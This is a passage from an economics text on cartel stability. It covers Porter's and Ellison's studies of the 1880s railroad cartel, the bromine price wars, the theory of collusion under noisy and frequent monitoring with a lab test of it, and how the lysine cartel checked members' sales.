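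The economist Thomas Ulen compiled press reports of when the agreement was holding. The table below compares these reports with the price wars that Mariuzzo and Walsh identified when they replicated Robert Porter's statistical method.

| Year | Weeks with lakes open | War weeks in press reports | War weeks by Porter's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 28 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 33 | 4 | 11 |
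| 1883 | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 29 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 (16 weeks) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 188 | 125 | 82 |

### Porter's hidden switch

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether changes in demand and costs could explain the movements in price by themselves, or whether the railroads had also switched between colluding and competing. The model has one equation for demand and one for pricing:

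ln Q = a₀ − ε ln P + a₁L + u

ln P = b₀ + b₁ ln Q + b₂I + v

Q is the tonnage of grain and P is the official rate. L is 1 when the lakes are open and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 in weeks of collusion and 0 in weeks of price war. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which shipments fall when the rate rises by 1 percent. The terms u and v are random shocks, and the pricing equation also allows for changes in membership. If the railroads never switched between collusion and price war, b₂ is zero.

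Price and tonnage affect each other, so Porter needed outside sources of variation to separate the two effects. He estimated how shippers respond to price using the price changes caused by switches between collusion and war, which did not come from demand. The opening and closing of the lakes changed tonnage for reasons unrelated to the railroads' costs, so he used it to estimate how their pricing responds to tonnage.

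Porter first used the press reports to identify which weeks were collusive and which were price wars. He then treated I, the variable that marks whether a week was collusive, as unknown. He assumed that each week had the same chance of being collusive and that the shocks were normally distributed, and chose the parameter values that made the observed prices and shipments most likely. Without some assumption about the distribution of the shocks, he could not have used the data to distinguish a price war from an ordinary run of low prices.

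Errors in the press reports would make price wars look milder than they were. Suppose the true rate is 25 cents under collusion and 15 cents in a war, and a fifth of the weeks under each label are misclassified. The average rates would then appear to be 23 and 17 cents, a gap of 6 cents instead of 10. *Switching Regression Models* (Lee and Porter, 1984) analysed the bias from such errors and derived the best rule for classifying each week.

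Porter rejected the hypothesis that the railroads never switched between collusion and price wars. The hidden-switch model fitted the data better than the press reports did, and it classified about 28 percent of weeks as price wars. Lee and Porter also found that the railroads had reverted to noncooperative behaviour and that this significantly lowered the price.

Mariuzzo and Walsh re-estimated the model in several ways. The gaps below are calculated from their coefficients, holding everything else constant. The last column shows the share of the variation in price that the pricing equation explains.

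| Source of the collusive weeks | Price under collusion | Shipments under collusion | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 36% higher | 20% lower | 32% |
| Porter's hidden switch | 68% higher | 37% lower | 78% |
| Rates in a Senate report | 52% higher | 27% lower | 67% |

According to the estimates that treat switches between collusion and price wars as unobserved, the railroads carried more than a third less grain when they colluded but took in about 6 percent more revenue from it.

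The Senate report, published in 1893, recorded the rate that all the railroads were supposed to charge. Mariuzzo and Walsh counted a week as stable when the cartel's rate matched this official rate. Their stable weeks were very similar to the ones Porter had estimated without seeing the report, which supports his dates. But under their definition, a low official rate itself makes a week count as unstable, so the similarity can't show why the rate was low.

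### Cournot or monopoly?

The size of the price gap does not show how close the railroads came to a monopoly. Economists often measure this with a conduct parameter, θ, defined by

(P − MC)/P = θ/ε

where MC is marginal cost, the cost of carrying one more ton. θ is 0 if firms price at marginal cost and 1 if they act as a monopolist. For equal firms at the Cournot outcome, it is 1 divided by the number of firms.

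If the railroads priced at marginal cost during price wars, Porter's estimates imply that θ was 0.336 during collusion. Three equal firms would have about the same θ at the Cournot outcome, without colluding. This does not fit Green and Porter's model well, because firms in that model produce Cournot output during price wars and less when they collude.

The low figure depends on the elasticity of demand, which Porter estimated to be below 1. If demand were that inelastic, a monopolist would raise the price, because it would earn more revenue from carrying less freight. Either the cartel charged well below the monopoly price, or demand was more elastic than Porter estimated.

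Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, allowed for demand shocks that last several weeks and found that demand was more elastic. According to Orzach (2022), in *Problem Set 5 Solutions*, the answers to an MIT exercise that uses Porter's data, this raised the estimated elasticity from 0.84 to 1.80. One possible reason is that price wars tend to start when demand is weak, so low prices coincide with weak demand and shippers seem less responsive to price than they are.

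With the higher elasticity, θ during collusion is 0.85, fairly close to monopoly. If the railroads reverted to the Cournot outcome for four equal firms during price wars, instead of pricing at marginal cost, the same formula gives 0.98. The railroads may have colluded almost perfectly or barely at all, depending on how one models demand.

### Ellison's search for a trigger

Porter showed that there were two levels of pricing, but Green and Porter's theory also predicts how wars start and how long they last. Porter's statistical model assumed that each week's regime was independent of the previous week's, in which case the average war would last only about 1.4 weeks. Ellison let the chance of collusion depend on whether the railroads had colluded the week before. He found that wars were continuous episodes, as the theory requires, and that prices fell during them by about as much as Porter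 had estimated.

Ellison then tested whether suspicious events started the price wars. He compared each railroad's share of the traffic with its average over the previous twelve weeks, allowing for how much the share usually varied. An unusually large share might mean that the railroad was giving secret discounts, and an unusually small one that it was losing customers to a rival's. He also compared shares with the official allotments and tested for unexpected changes in total demand.

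Price wars were more likely to begin after demand had been unexpectedly low, which is close to Green and Porter's mechanism. They were also more likely after one railroad had gained an unusually large market share, which is closer to Stigler's test for secret discounts.

Both effects were only marginally significant. They were also too small for the theory to work, because a railroad that cheated would have raised the risk of a price war so little that its expected loss would not have outweighed its gain. Ellison also found signs that some railroads had given secret discounts, which no firm does in Green and Porter's equilibrium. A badly designed cartel would explain both findings. Its members may have started price wars in response to suspicious figures, as in the theory, but too unreliably to deter all cheating.

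Ellison later suggested other explanations for the weak triggers. The estimates may have misdated when the wars began, or he may have overlooked a stronger trigger. He also thought he had missed an opportunity by not estimating a version in which punishments had to be strong enough to deter cheating. Such a version would show how badly the data fit a cartel that deters cheating completely.

Ellison found less support for Rotemberg and Saloner's theory. He found little evidence that the railroads reduced their margins when demand was high, or that price wars were more common then.

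### A fall in demand that everyone could foresee

The railroads knew that they would lose traffic when the ice melted. In *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, Lobato and Walsh (1994) argue that this expectation could have forced the railroads to lower the official rate in advance. For simplicity, Lobato and Walsh assume that the fall in demand is permanent.

Suppose two price-setting firms can earn a joint monopoly profit of 30 per week while the lakes are closed and 10 per week once they open. If the discount factor is 0.6, a firm that undercuts its rival in the last closed week gains 15 and loses future profits worth only 7.5. To prevent this, the firms have to lower their price until their joint profit that week is 15. By the same reasoning, they can earn at most 25.9, 21.6 and 18 in the three weeks before that, and the full 30 in earlier weeks. The price therefore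 falls in each of the last four closed weeks, even though there has been no shock and neither firm is punishing the other.

The number of weeks left until the lakes opened helped to explain reductions in the winter rate, as did unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railroads. Lobato and Walsh had too few observations to study the months when the lakes were open. Mariuzzo and Walsh later found that instability was more likely in those months.

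The theoretical argument works only if firms are very impatient or slow to respond. A discount factor of 0.6 per week is implausibly low for a solvent business, and at 0.99 a firm that cheated in the same way would gain 15 and lose future profits worth 495. Cheating becomes profitable again if detection is slow and punishment is short. If the other firm took four weeks to notice and responded with a ten-week price war, the cheater would gain about 60 and lose less than 50. But the railroads received new tonnage figures every week, so they would have taken a month to detect cheating only if the figures were hard to interpret.

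Mariuzzo and Walsh studied the whole year using prices from the grain markets. They estimated the transport cost traders expected from the difference between the price of corn in Chicago and its price for future delivery in New York. Rates by water rose in late summer and autumn, as merchants hurried to fill their New York warehouses before the ice returned. The railroads' margins rose as well, and their profits were usually highest just before the lakes closed. In winter, their margins fell as the reopening of the lakes approached.

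For the same tonnage, margins were higher when demand was rising than when it was falling. Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory of collusion over a foreseeable demand cycle predicts this pattern, though Ellison had found no such seasonal effect. The pattern is not conclusive evidence of collusion, because rail rates had already varied with the seasons in 1878 and 1879, before the committee's figures begin. The estimated margin also includes any part of the price that the study's variables explain but its simple cost formula does not, so a seasonal change in costs may appear as a change in collusion.

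### Surprises in the grain market

The foreseeable opening and closing of the lakes did not explain the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh found that neither the number of weeks the lakes had been open nor the number of weeks until they reopened significantly predicted whether the agreement would hold the following week. None of Ellison's measures of unusual market shares was a significant predictor either.

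When the New York price of corn was higher than traders had predicted, the cartel was less likely to be stable the next week. A surprise of typical size raised the chance of instability by about 3 percentage points at first and by about 15 points in the long run. Mariuzzo and Walsh interpret this as support for Green and Porter's theory. On their account, the railroads saw a boom in New York but no corresponding increase in their own earnings, and could not be sure that their partners were keeping to the agreement.

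The direction of the effect is a problem for this interpretation. In Green and Porter's model, unexpectedly weak demand starts a war, and Ellison found the same for the railroads. Here the surprise is a high grain price, which Mariuzzo and Walsh treat as a sign of strong demand for transport, and which everyone could see in the newspapers. This is closer to Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, in which a boom that everyone can see makes collusion harder. The result would fit Green and Porter better if New York prices jumped because too little grain had arrived, since rail traffic would then have been weak.

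In their earlier paper, Mariuzzo and Walsh instead linked instability to unusually low rates on the lakes and canals. Those rates usually rose in the second half of the summer, but they didn't in 1881 and 1885, the two years with the most weeks of price war. Both explanations could be right, since many things could have upset the agreement, but together they don't identify a single trigger that the railroads consistently responded to.

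### New railroads and old debts

Each new member of the cartel wanted a share of the traffic, which the others had to give up. The Grand Trunk entered in 1880 and the Chicago and Atlantic in 1883, and prolonged price wars followed each entry the next year. The timing suggests that entry led to price wars, but there are only two cases. The statistical studies also disagree. Lobato and Walsh found that entry mattered for the winter rate, while Mariuzzo and Walsh found that the number of railroads had no significant effect on stability.

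Another explanation is that the railroads owed too much money. An indebted firm needs cash now and may go bankrupt before it benefits from cooperation, so debt acts much like a lower discount factor. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the committee with a cartel of express companies in the same period. Those companies were all creditors, and their cartel never broke down. The study also uses a slightly modified version of the standard model of repeated collusion to show that heavily indebted firms are less likely to maintain an agreement.

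A comparison of two cartels cannot rule out other differences between them. Debt alone also does not explain the timing of the wars, because the railroads were presumably in debt in the peaceful years of 1880 and 1883 as well as in the war years of 1881 and 1885. It better explains why a disturbance could upset the agreement so easily. It would also make Lobato and Walsh's argument, which requires impatient firms, more plausible.

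### Why prices alone do not settle it

Some of these disagreements come from the limits of the price data. Porter uses the official rate, which leaves out secret discounts. Some railroads may have been breaking the agreement in weeks when the official rate was high, and a cut in that rate may only have made public what shippers were already paying.

Researchers also can't always tell from prices and quantities whether firms are colluding. Suppose demand falls by the same amount each time the price rises by a cent. A monopolist with a constant marginal cost will then charge a price that rises in a straight line with the quantity it sells. Orzach points out that competitive firms will too if their marginal cost rises with output. A switch between two levels of conduct can also look like a switch between two levels of cost. To tell them apart, a researcher has to assume, for example, that costs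 did not change or that firms priced at marginal cost during price wars.

The results can be sensitive to such assumptions. When Orzach replaces Porter's form of the demand equation with a straight line, the price gap is only 24 percent. One way of calculating θ then gives 0.186, roughly the Cournot outcome for five firms. Another way, which should give the same answer, gives a meaningless value of −1.79.

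Shcherbakov and Wakamori (2015) tried to improve on such estimates with data on each railroad's shipments. They measured collusion as the proportion by which members cut output below a competitive benchmark, and let it vary over time. This responds to Kenneth Corts's 1999 criticism that estimates of average conduct can be wrong when firms' behaviour changes with demand. But even an accurate measure of how much the railroads restricted output would not show why they stopped restricting it.

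A low price between two periods of high prices could be a punishment the cartel's members had planned, a collapse of the agreement followed by a new one, or pressure by one member for a larger share. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion*, notes that Green and Porter's model often predicts the same prices as the older idea of breakdown and recovery. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing what the firms believed and what they were trying to achieve.

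### Letters from the bromine cartel

Levenstein studied price wars in the bromine industry. Bromine was then used mainly in sedatives, and American and German producers colluded for most of the period from 1885 to 1914. The Dow Chemical Company's archive preserves contracts, internal memoranda and letters between competitors. Six price wars interrupted the collusion. Levenstein dated them from the trade press and company documents instead of inferring them from prices, and classified them by their main cause.

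| Price war | Length | Total fall in price | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–1887 | 22 weeks | 6% | Bargaining |
| 1888 | 12 weeks | 4% | Monitoring |
| 1891–1892 | 82 weeks | 39% | Bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 weeks | 43% | Monitoring |
| 1903 | 21 weeks | 0% | Bargaining |
| 1905–1908 | 201 weeks | 57% | Bargaining |

The two wars that Levenstein attributes to monitoring problems were misunderstandings. In 1888 the Germans noticed American bromides in Europe and concluded that the Americans had broken an agreement to stay out of each other's markets. Customers who were not bound by the agreement may have resold the goods. In 1902 Dow began selling through new distributors, and the old ones cut their prices because they took this as a sign that Dow would undercut them. Both wars ended soon after the firms wrote to each other to reaffirm that they would not compete on price.

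These wars resemble those in Green and Porter's model in that apparently nobody had cheated. But the firms in the model know that nobody has cheated and fight anyway, whereas the bromine producers fought because they thought someone had cheated or was about to, and stopped once they had cleared up the suspicion. Levenstein describes monitoring wars as short and mild, though the price fell by 43 percent in 1902. Even then it stayed above her estimate of the Cournot price.

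The long wars were about how to divide the profits. In 1891 a set of contracts expired, and the producers and their distributors could not agree on new terms. In 1905 the Germans responded to Dow's sales in Europe by offering bromides in New York at 15 cents a pound, half the market price, despite a 7-cent import duty. They did this publicly because they wanted Dow to leave Europe. Herbert Dow, the company's founder, later wrote that the Germans seemed to follow a rule that a firm could claim in a truce whatever market share it could win in a fight. Such a rule gives both sides a reason to fight harder. The war ended in 1908 with a written agreement in which Dow left the European market in return for up to $32,000 a year.

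The six wars lasted 344 weeks, and the two caused by monitoring problems accounted for only 18 of those weeks. A researcher with only price data could easily have taken the other four for punishments too, since collusion resumed after each one.

The letters more strongly support another part of the theory, that the threat of a price war can deter firms from breaking a cartel agreement. In 1896 Dow's predecessor, the Midland Chemical Company, considered leaving the cartel. It could produce more than 350,000 pounds a year but accepted a limit of 200,000, largely because it believed that the distributors had 800,000 pounds of bromine in storage and would put it on the market. The company's treasurer warned that Midland would come out of such a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg". When the First World War prevented the Germans from retaliating, Dow raised its price and offered bromides to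 British buyers within days.

Evidence of this kind from the railroads is mixed. Levenstein suggests that their price wars may have been real collapses of the cartel, caused by secret discounts, new competitors and debt. Even Fink called the arrangement a "house of cards". But one was a bargaining war, in which the Chicago and Grand Trunk slashed its rates to show its dissatisfaction with its share of the livestock traffic. It ended when arbitrators agreed with the railroad.

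Ulen (1979), in *A Critique of Cartel Theory*, describes a third pattern. In several historical cases, cartels seem to have discovered a member cheating, matched its price for a while and then returned together to the monopoly price. In this pattern, the price cut punishes actual cheating. Ulen quotes John Murray Forbes, a railroad president of the period, who seems to have expected some cheating and thought it worth tolerating: "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition."

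## Why reacting faster to noisy news can make collusion impossible

When firms can see each other's output, reacting faster makes collusion easier. In the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output, a firm that cheats gains 2.25 a year until its partner responds, then loses 2 a year forever. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the present value of that loss is about 20. If the partner responds within a day, the cheating firm gains less than 0.01 before the losses begin.

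The political scientist Robert Axelrod therefore recommended more frequent interaction to promote cooperation. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, quote this advice and describe an experiment by Friedman and Oprea that supports it. The median rate of cooperation reached 90 percent when players in a prisoner's dilemma could change their actions almost continuously, and was close to zero when they could change them only once.

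Those players had perfect monitoring. Firms that see only a noisy price may find it harder to collude if they can react quickly.

### Three conditions that rule out collusion

In 2007, Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that two firms cannot profitably collude if three conditions hold. First, the firms sell identical goods and choose quantities, so the price depends only on their total output. Second, noisy news about the price arrives continuously, without sudden events. Third, the firms can change their output quickly in response. As the time between output decisions shrinks towards zero, the most they can earn in equilibrium falls to the Cournot profit. The theorem covers equilibria in which firms base their output on past prices.

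In one numerical example, the interest rate is 10 percent a year, and full collusion would raise profits 12.5 percent above the Cournot level. Firms that choose their output 100 times a year can gain at most about 1.5 percent. Profits fall as firms adjust output more often than once a year, but they also fall if firms adjust it very rarely, because a firm that cheats then keeps its gain for too long.

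The result also holds if the price adjusts gradually to changes in output. Anyone can then tell from the price level whether the firms have been colluding. But a firm that cheats briefly hardly moves the price, so the others still cannot tell whether it has just cheated.

### How the false alarms add up

Let D be the length of time between output decisions. At the end of each interval, the firms compare the average price with a trigger price and start a price war if the average is lower, as in Green and Porter's model.

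A firm's gain from producing a little more during one interval is proportional to the interval's length, D. The extra output lowers the average price by the same amount however short the interval is. But random price movements average out less over a short interval, so the standard deviation of the average price is proportional to 1/√D. Measured in standard deviations, the fall in price is therefore proportional to √D. If the interval becomes a hundred times shorter, the gain from cheating shrinks to a hundredth of its former size, but the fall in price, measured in standard deviations, shrinks only to a tenth.

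This means that each price war can be milder, but the firms also test for cheating a hundred times as often. Suppose that each extra unit of output earns a firm 1 per unit of time and lowers the price by 1, and that the price averaged over one unit of time has a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the chance of a false alarm in one interval and h the height of the normal curve at the threshold. A small amount of extra output raises the chance of a war by h√D per unit. To offset a gain of D, a war has to cost the firm √D/h. There are 1/D tests per unit of time, so false alarms cost

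(1/D) × a × √D/h = a/(h√D)

With a threshold 1.65 standard deviations below the average, a is about 0.049 and h about 0.102.

| Interval D | Tests per unit of time | False alarms per unit of time | Loss each war must impose | Cost of false alarms per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 0.48 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.20 | 4.9 | 0.97 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.98 | 4.8 |

The profit from collusion per unit of time doesn't depend on D, so as D shrinks, false alarms eventually cost more than collusion is worth. When both firms in the duopoly produce 3 units, each earns 2 more than at the Cournot outcome. Each firm could gain 3 per unit of extra output by cheating, so with the same noise, false alarms cost it three times the figures in the table. That is 1.45 when D is 1, which leaves some profit from colluding, but 2.9 when D is 1/4, which is more than the 2 it gains from collusion.

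The firms could restrict output less. If each produces 4 − x units, collusion earns it an extra 4x − 2x², while the temptation is 3x. Both shrink as x falls toward zero. With this threshold, once D is below about 0.13, the losses from false alarms exceed the gains from collusion however small the restriction is.

A stricter threshold would reduce the cost of false alarms, but price wars would have to be harsher. To bring the cost back down to 0.48 when D is 1/100, the firms would need a threshold of about 20.6 standard deviations, and a price war would have to impose a loss with more than 90 digits. No firm can lose that much, because it can always shut down and earn nothing.

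If the largest possible loss is 20, the firms do best to impose it in every price war and set the threshold accordingly. False alarms then cost 0.42, 0.74 and 3.1 for the three intervals, only slightly less than with the fixed threshold.

### Why the firms cannot wait for better evidence

Firms with a short D might seem able to ignore most of the prices. If they can change output every quarter, they could agree to hold it constant all year and judge each other only on the annual average. False alarms would then cost 0.48 instead of 0.97.

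But neither firm would want to keep its output constant. If the price is high in the first quarter, a price war at the end of the year becomes unlikely, so a firm can safely produce more. If the price is low, it will want to cut back to avoid a war. It also expects its partner to cut back, so the two will share the cost of making up for a bad start. Each firm therefore has an extra reason to overproduce in the first quarter, since it keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the later cost.

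Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider this last effect decisive, because a single decision maker could only benefit from being able to react. They also asked what would happen if firms could choose their own D. If each could see the other's choice, they would agree on an intermediate value. If they could choose secretly, each would make D as short as possible to react to the price, and collusion would fail.

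### Why payments between the firms do not help

As before, a payment that restrains one firm tempts the other, so payments cannot replace price wars. Suppose that after a low price firm A pays firm B an amount t, in money or in future market share, and that a war may also cost them L_A and L_B. If cheating gains them g_A and g_B and raises the chance of a low price by c, deterring both requires

g_A ≤ c(L_A + t) and g_B ≤ c(L_B − t)

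Adding these gives g_A + g_B ≤ c(L_A + L_B). The payment drops out, so the firms' combined loss from wars has to be as large as it would be without payments, even if a court would enforce them.

Unequal outputs do not solve the problem either. In the duopoly, a firm producing q units gains P − q per unit of extra output, where P is the price. The two firms' gains add up to 2P minus their total output, however they divide that output. If the firms took turns as monopolist, extending the monopolist's turn after a low price would discourage the idle firm from producing but tempt the monopolist to overproduce.

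This argument fails if each firm's capacity equals the monopoly output. The firms can then take turns producing at full capacity, with the active firm handing its revenue to the idle one. The active firm cannot overproduce, and the idle firm has no reason to produce, because it receives all of the industry's revenue and its own output would only reduce that revenue. The firms can therefore earn the full monopoly profit however quickly they react.

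Fines paid to an outsider could also restore almost full collusion, but only if their size were unlimited. When firms sell different products, they can sometimes tell whom to punish, but this helps only if the products differ enough.

Firms may also be able to collude by talking to each other. Rahman (2014), in *The Power of Communication*, considers the same kind of market without side payments and proposes two methods, secret monitoring and infrequent coordination. A trade association could run either method by passing messages between the firms. The theorem therefore gives more reason to doubt that firms can collude by only watching the price than to doubt that an organized cartel can.

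### News that comes as sudden events

Quick reactions do less harm when the evidence of cheating comes as sudden events. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) show this in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* with an example of two partners who each either work or shirk. If both work, each earns 2 per unit of time. If only one works, that partner loses 1 and the other earns 4. If neither works, both earn nothing.

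Suppose the partners run a machine that breaks down on average 0.25 times per unit of time if both work and 3.25 times if one shirks. A partner who shirks gains 2 per unit of time but causes three extra breakdowns, so the threat of losing 2/3 after each breakdown deters shirking. If both work, they suffer this loss 0.25 times per unit of time, which lowers each partner's payoff by about 0.17, to 1.83. Because the gain from shirking and the chance of a breakdown are both proportional to the length of the interval, that length does not affect the result.

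Good news is much less useful for this kind of punishment. Suppose instead that the partners learn about each other's effort only from sales to large clients, which occur 8 times per unit of time if both work and 5 times if one shirks. If they can react every hundredth of a unit of time, they will see no sale in 92 percent of intervals when both work and in 95 percent when one shirks. If they deterred shirking by punishing both partners after every interval without a sale, each would lose about 66 per unit of time.

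The partners would do better to take turns working, with the idle partner paying the other something after each sale. Each can then average up to 1.5. If revenue comes from many small customers and so arrives almost continuously, the best average is also 1.5. Payments can work in this partnership because the idle partner cannot shirk any further, whereas in the duopoly either firm can always produce a little more.

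In general, Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that players who react quickly can use sudden events both to punish everyone and to transfer profit between players, but can use continuous news only for transfers. Colluding firms often have both kinds of information. Makers of a chemical can follow the price of futures on their product almost continuously, but each change is weak evidence about whether anyone is cheating. They can also watch large clients' purchases, which are rarer and more informative. For firms that react quickly, the lost customers in Stigler's theory may therefore be better evidence of cheating than the market price.

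### Releasing information in batches

Firms that cannot help reacting to each price may do better if they learn the prices late. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, a shorter time between decisions and faster release of information. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two changes harm it when the interest rate is already low.

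In the partnership with breakdowns, suppose an accountant records them and reports once per unit of time. The partners can then ignore a single breakdown and punish each other only after a report of two or more. If both work, only 2.6 percent of reports contain two or more breakdowns, but if one partner shirks throughout the period, the chance rises to 84 percent. To deter even brief shirking, each punishment has to lower a partner's payoff by 3.4 instead of 0.67, but punishments are so rare that the average loss falls from 0.17 to 0.09. Each partner keeps 1.91 instead of 1.83, ignoring discounting within the reporting period.

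The same applies to colluding firms that see a price. If they could change their output 100 times per unit of time but saw the average price only once, the loss from false alarms would be 0.48 instead of 4.8, because the firms would have nothing to react to in between. Sannikov and Skrzypacz conclude that the frequency that matters is that of decisions or of data, whichever is lower.

Firms that see prices continuously could also ignore them and rely on an independent industry survey that comes out at fixed intervals. This works if the errors in the survey are unrelated to the noise in the price. A firm then cannot use the price to predict whether the next survey will start a price war.

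Very long delays also make collusion harder, because they give a firm that cheats more time before its rivals respond. Publishing market data quickly may hinder collusion in some markets, but it would help firms collude if the data clearly showed what each firm had done.

### A laboratory test

Bigoni and colleagues tested the prediction that collusion is easiest at an intermediate speed. Each of their 288 participants played seven repeated games with different partners. Each player chose to produce 3 or 4 units, and the price was 12 minus total output plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. After a fixed cost of 16, the expected profits were the same as in the partnership. The players saw the price but not each other's output.

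In different versions of the experiment, players could change their output every one, two or three periods. After each interval the game continued with a probability of 90, 82 or 74 percent, respectively, so the expected length was about 10 to 12 periods in every version. In theory, players could sustain collusion only with the two-period interval, because the price was too noisy with the shorter one and cheating was too profitable with the longer one.

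Half the participants could not communicate. The others could chat freely for two minutes before each game.

| Interval between decisions | Collusion possible in theory | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Average length of initial cooperation with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | No | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| 2 periods | Yes | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| 3 periods | No | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

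Without chat, cooperation fell to a low level in all three versions, and the differences between them were not significant. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012), an earlier report on fewer sessions, had found that cooperation declined with experience at intervals of one and three periods but not at two. The larger experiment did not show this difference.

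With chat, cooperation rose and then fell as the interval lengthened, as predicted, but the effect was small and the raw cooperation rates did not differ significantly. By chance, the games with an interval of two periods lasted longer, which gave cooperation more time to break down. After controlling for game length, cooperation was 11 percentage points lower at one period and 13 points lower at three periods than at two. Initial cooperation also lasted about twice as long at two periods as at the other intervals, partly because those games were longer. The difference between one and two periods was not significant after controlling for game length.

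The experiment was very unlikely to produce a large effect, because the incentives in the three versions were very similar. Even with the best trigger price, a firm that cheated could expect to lose about 0.5 percent less than it gained when the interval was one period, 1 percent more when it was two and 6 percent less when it was three. The results therefore only weakly support the theory, but the lack of a strong pattern is not much evidence against it. Bigoni and colleagues suggested using intervals that differ more.

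Chat had a much larger effect than speed. It roughly tripled cooperation, even in the versions where collusion cannot last in theory. The messages suggest that many players understood the danger of reacting too quickly. Players discussed being lenient after a low price in 18.5 percent of chats when they could react every period, compared with 9.5 percent when they could react every two periods and 4.8 percent when they could react every three. One player wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". When players could react every one or two periods, pairs that discussed leniency cooperated for longer, although nothing they said was binding.

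## How real cartels checked on members: sales reports, audits and compensation

Firms that can meet in secret can tell each other how much they have sold and compare the figures with agreed quotas, rather than inferring cheating from the market price. Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006) draws on about 20 European Commission decisions and finds that cartel members monitored prices, but that monitoring sales mattered more.

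The international cartels in lysine, citric acid and vitamins are some of the best-documented examples of cartels that checked on their members. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) explain in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* that producers of lysine and citric acid typically negotiated prices with one industrial buyer at a time, so neither their prices nor their sales were public. Without sales reports, they would have had to guess from lost customers whether other members were cheating, like the firms in Stigler's theory.

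### Lysine

Feed mills add lysine, an amino acid, to food for pigs and poultry. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001), Ajinomoto and Kyowa of Japan and Sewon of South Korea had been fixing lysine prices since at least 1990. Cheil, also South Korean, and Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain processor, entered the market in 1991. ADM's plant roughly doubled the world's capacity, and by the summer of 1992 the price had fallen by about half since the beginning of 1991. ADM joined the cartel in June 1992. The cartel lasted until the FBI searched members' offices in June 1995.

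At first the five firms agreed on prices but not on how much each could sell. Harrington and Skrzypacz list quotas for 1992 as agreed, but according to the Commission, Ajinomoto and Kyowa only proposed them and the Korean firms did not accept. Prices rose in late 1992, then fell again as the members accused each other of breaking the agreement. The members thought their failure to agree on quotas had helped cause the fall.

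*Cartel Meeting in Irvine, California*, the U.S. Department of Justice's transcript of an FBI videotape, shows that in October 1993 ADM and Ajinomoto estimated the market would grow by about 14,000 tons in a year. They decided that each of the other three firms could sell 2,000 tons more than in 1993, leaving about 8,000 tons of growth for the two of them to share. Sewon and Cheil wanted more. In December, Sewon and the three larger firms agreed on quotas for 1994, though Sewon's exact figure remained in dispute. Cheil accepted a quota the following March.

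| Member | Proposed quota for 1992 (tons) | Quota for 1994 (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 | 84,000 |
| ADM | 48,000 | 67,000 plus part of the year's growth |
| Kyowa | 37,000 | 46,000 |
| Sewon | 20,500 | 34,000 or 37,000 |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 17,000 |

From January 1994, the lysine producers reported their regional sales to Ajinomoto within 15 days of the end of each month, though Cheil joined the system only in March. Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto manager, put the figures into a spreadsheet, which the members reviewed at their quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year was supposed to buy the excess from firms that had sold less. Harrington and Montero (2014) point out that a quota cartel can monitor and enforce on different timetables. The lysine producers reported sales monthly but settled up only once a year.

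Terrance Wilson of ADM explained the scheme's purpose at a meeting transcribed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cartel Meeting in Maui, Hawaii*. If ADM could be sure of selling its 67,000 tons by the end of the year, Wilson told the others, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for". He also warned them not to believe buyers who claimed that another member had offered a lower price. Stigler had expected buyers to invent such offers, but the lysine producers could check the claims against the sales reports, because a member undercutting the others would be ahead of its quota.

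In January 1995, the members reported their December sales and added up their totals for 1994. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cartel Meeting in Atlanta, Georgia*, ADM had sold 68,334 tons, 2 percent more than its basic quota, and Kyowa had sold 47,554 tons, about 3 percent more than its quota. The members described Kyowa's result as "right on target". The Commission also found that the members' market shares at the end of 1994 were almost identical to the agreed shares.

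### The dispute with Sewon

Sewon did not trust the other firms' figures. It agreed to a quota of 34,000 tons for 1994 if an independent auditor checked the others' 1992 sales volumes. Otherwise it wanted 37,000 tons. The Japanese firms wanted each company to use its own accountants, while Sewon wanted one accounting firm to examine them all. In May 1994, Ajinomoto told Sewon that it was selling too fast to stay within a 34,000-ton quota and would have to buy the excess at the end of the year. Sewon replied that there had been no independent audit, so its quota was 37,000 tons. By August, Ajinomoto had accepted the higher figure for that year, so the other firms had in effect given up 3,000 tons to avoid an outside audit.

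For 1995, Sewon demanded 50,000 tons. ADM threatened to start a price war and to raise its own sales in South Korea, Sewon's home market, from 1,000 to 5,000 tons a year. The second threat would have hurt Sewon far more than the other firms, whereas a price war in Green and Porter's model hurts every firm. ADM could target Sewon because everyone knew which firm wanted to exceed its share. Ajinomoto instead offered to buy 6,000 tons of Sewon's output and sell it under its own brand, but Sewon refused.

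Sewon never accepted a quota for 1995, and it soon stopped reporting its sales. By April, the other members had to estimate its sales in Europe. The reports and year-end purchases could help enforce quotas that firms had accepted, but they could not help firms agree on what the quotas should be.

### Citric acid

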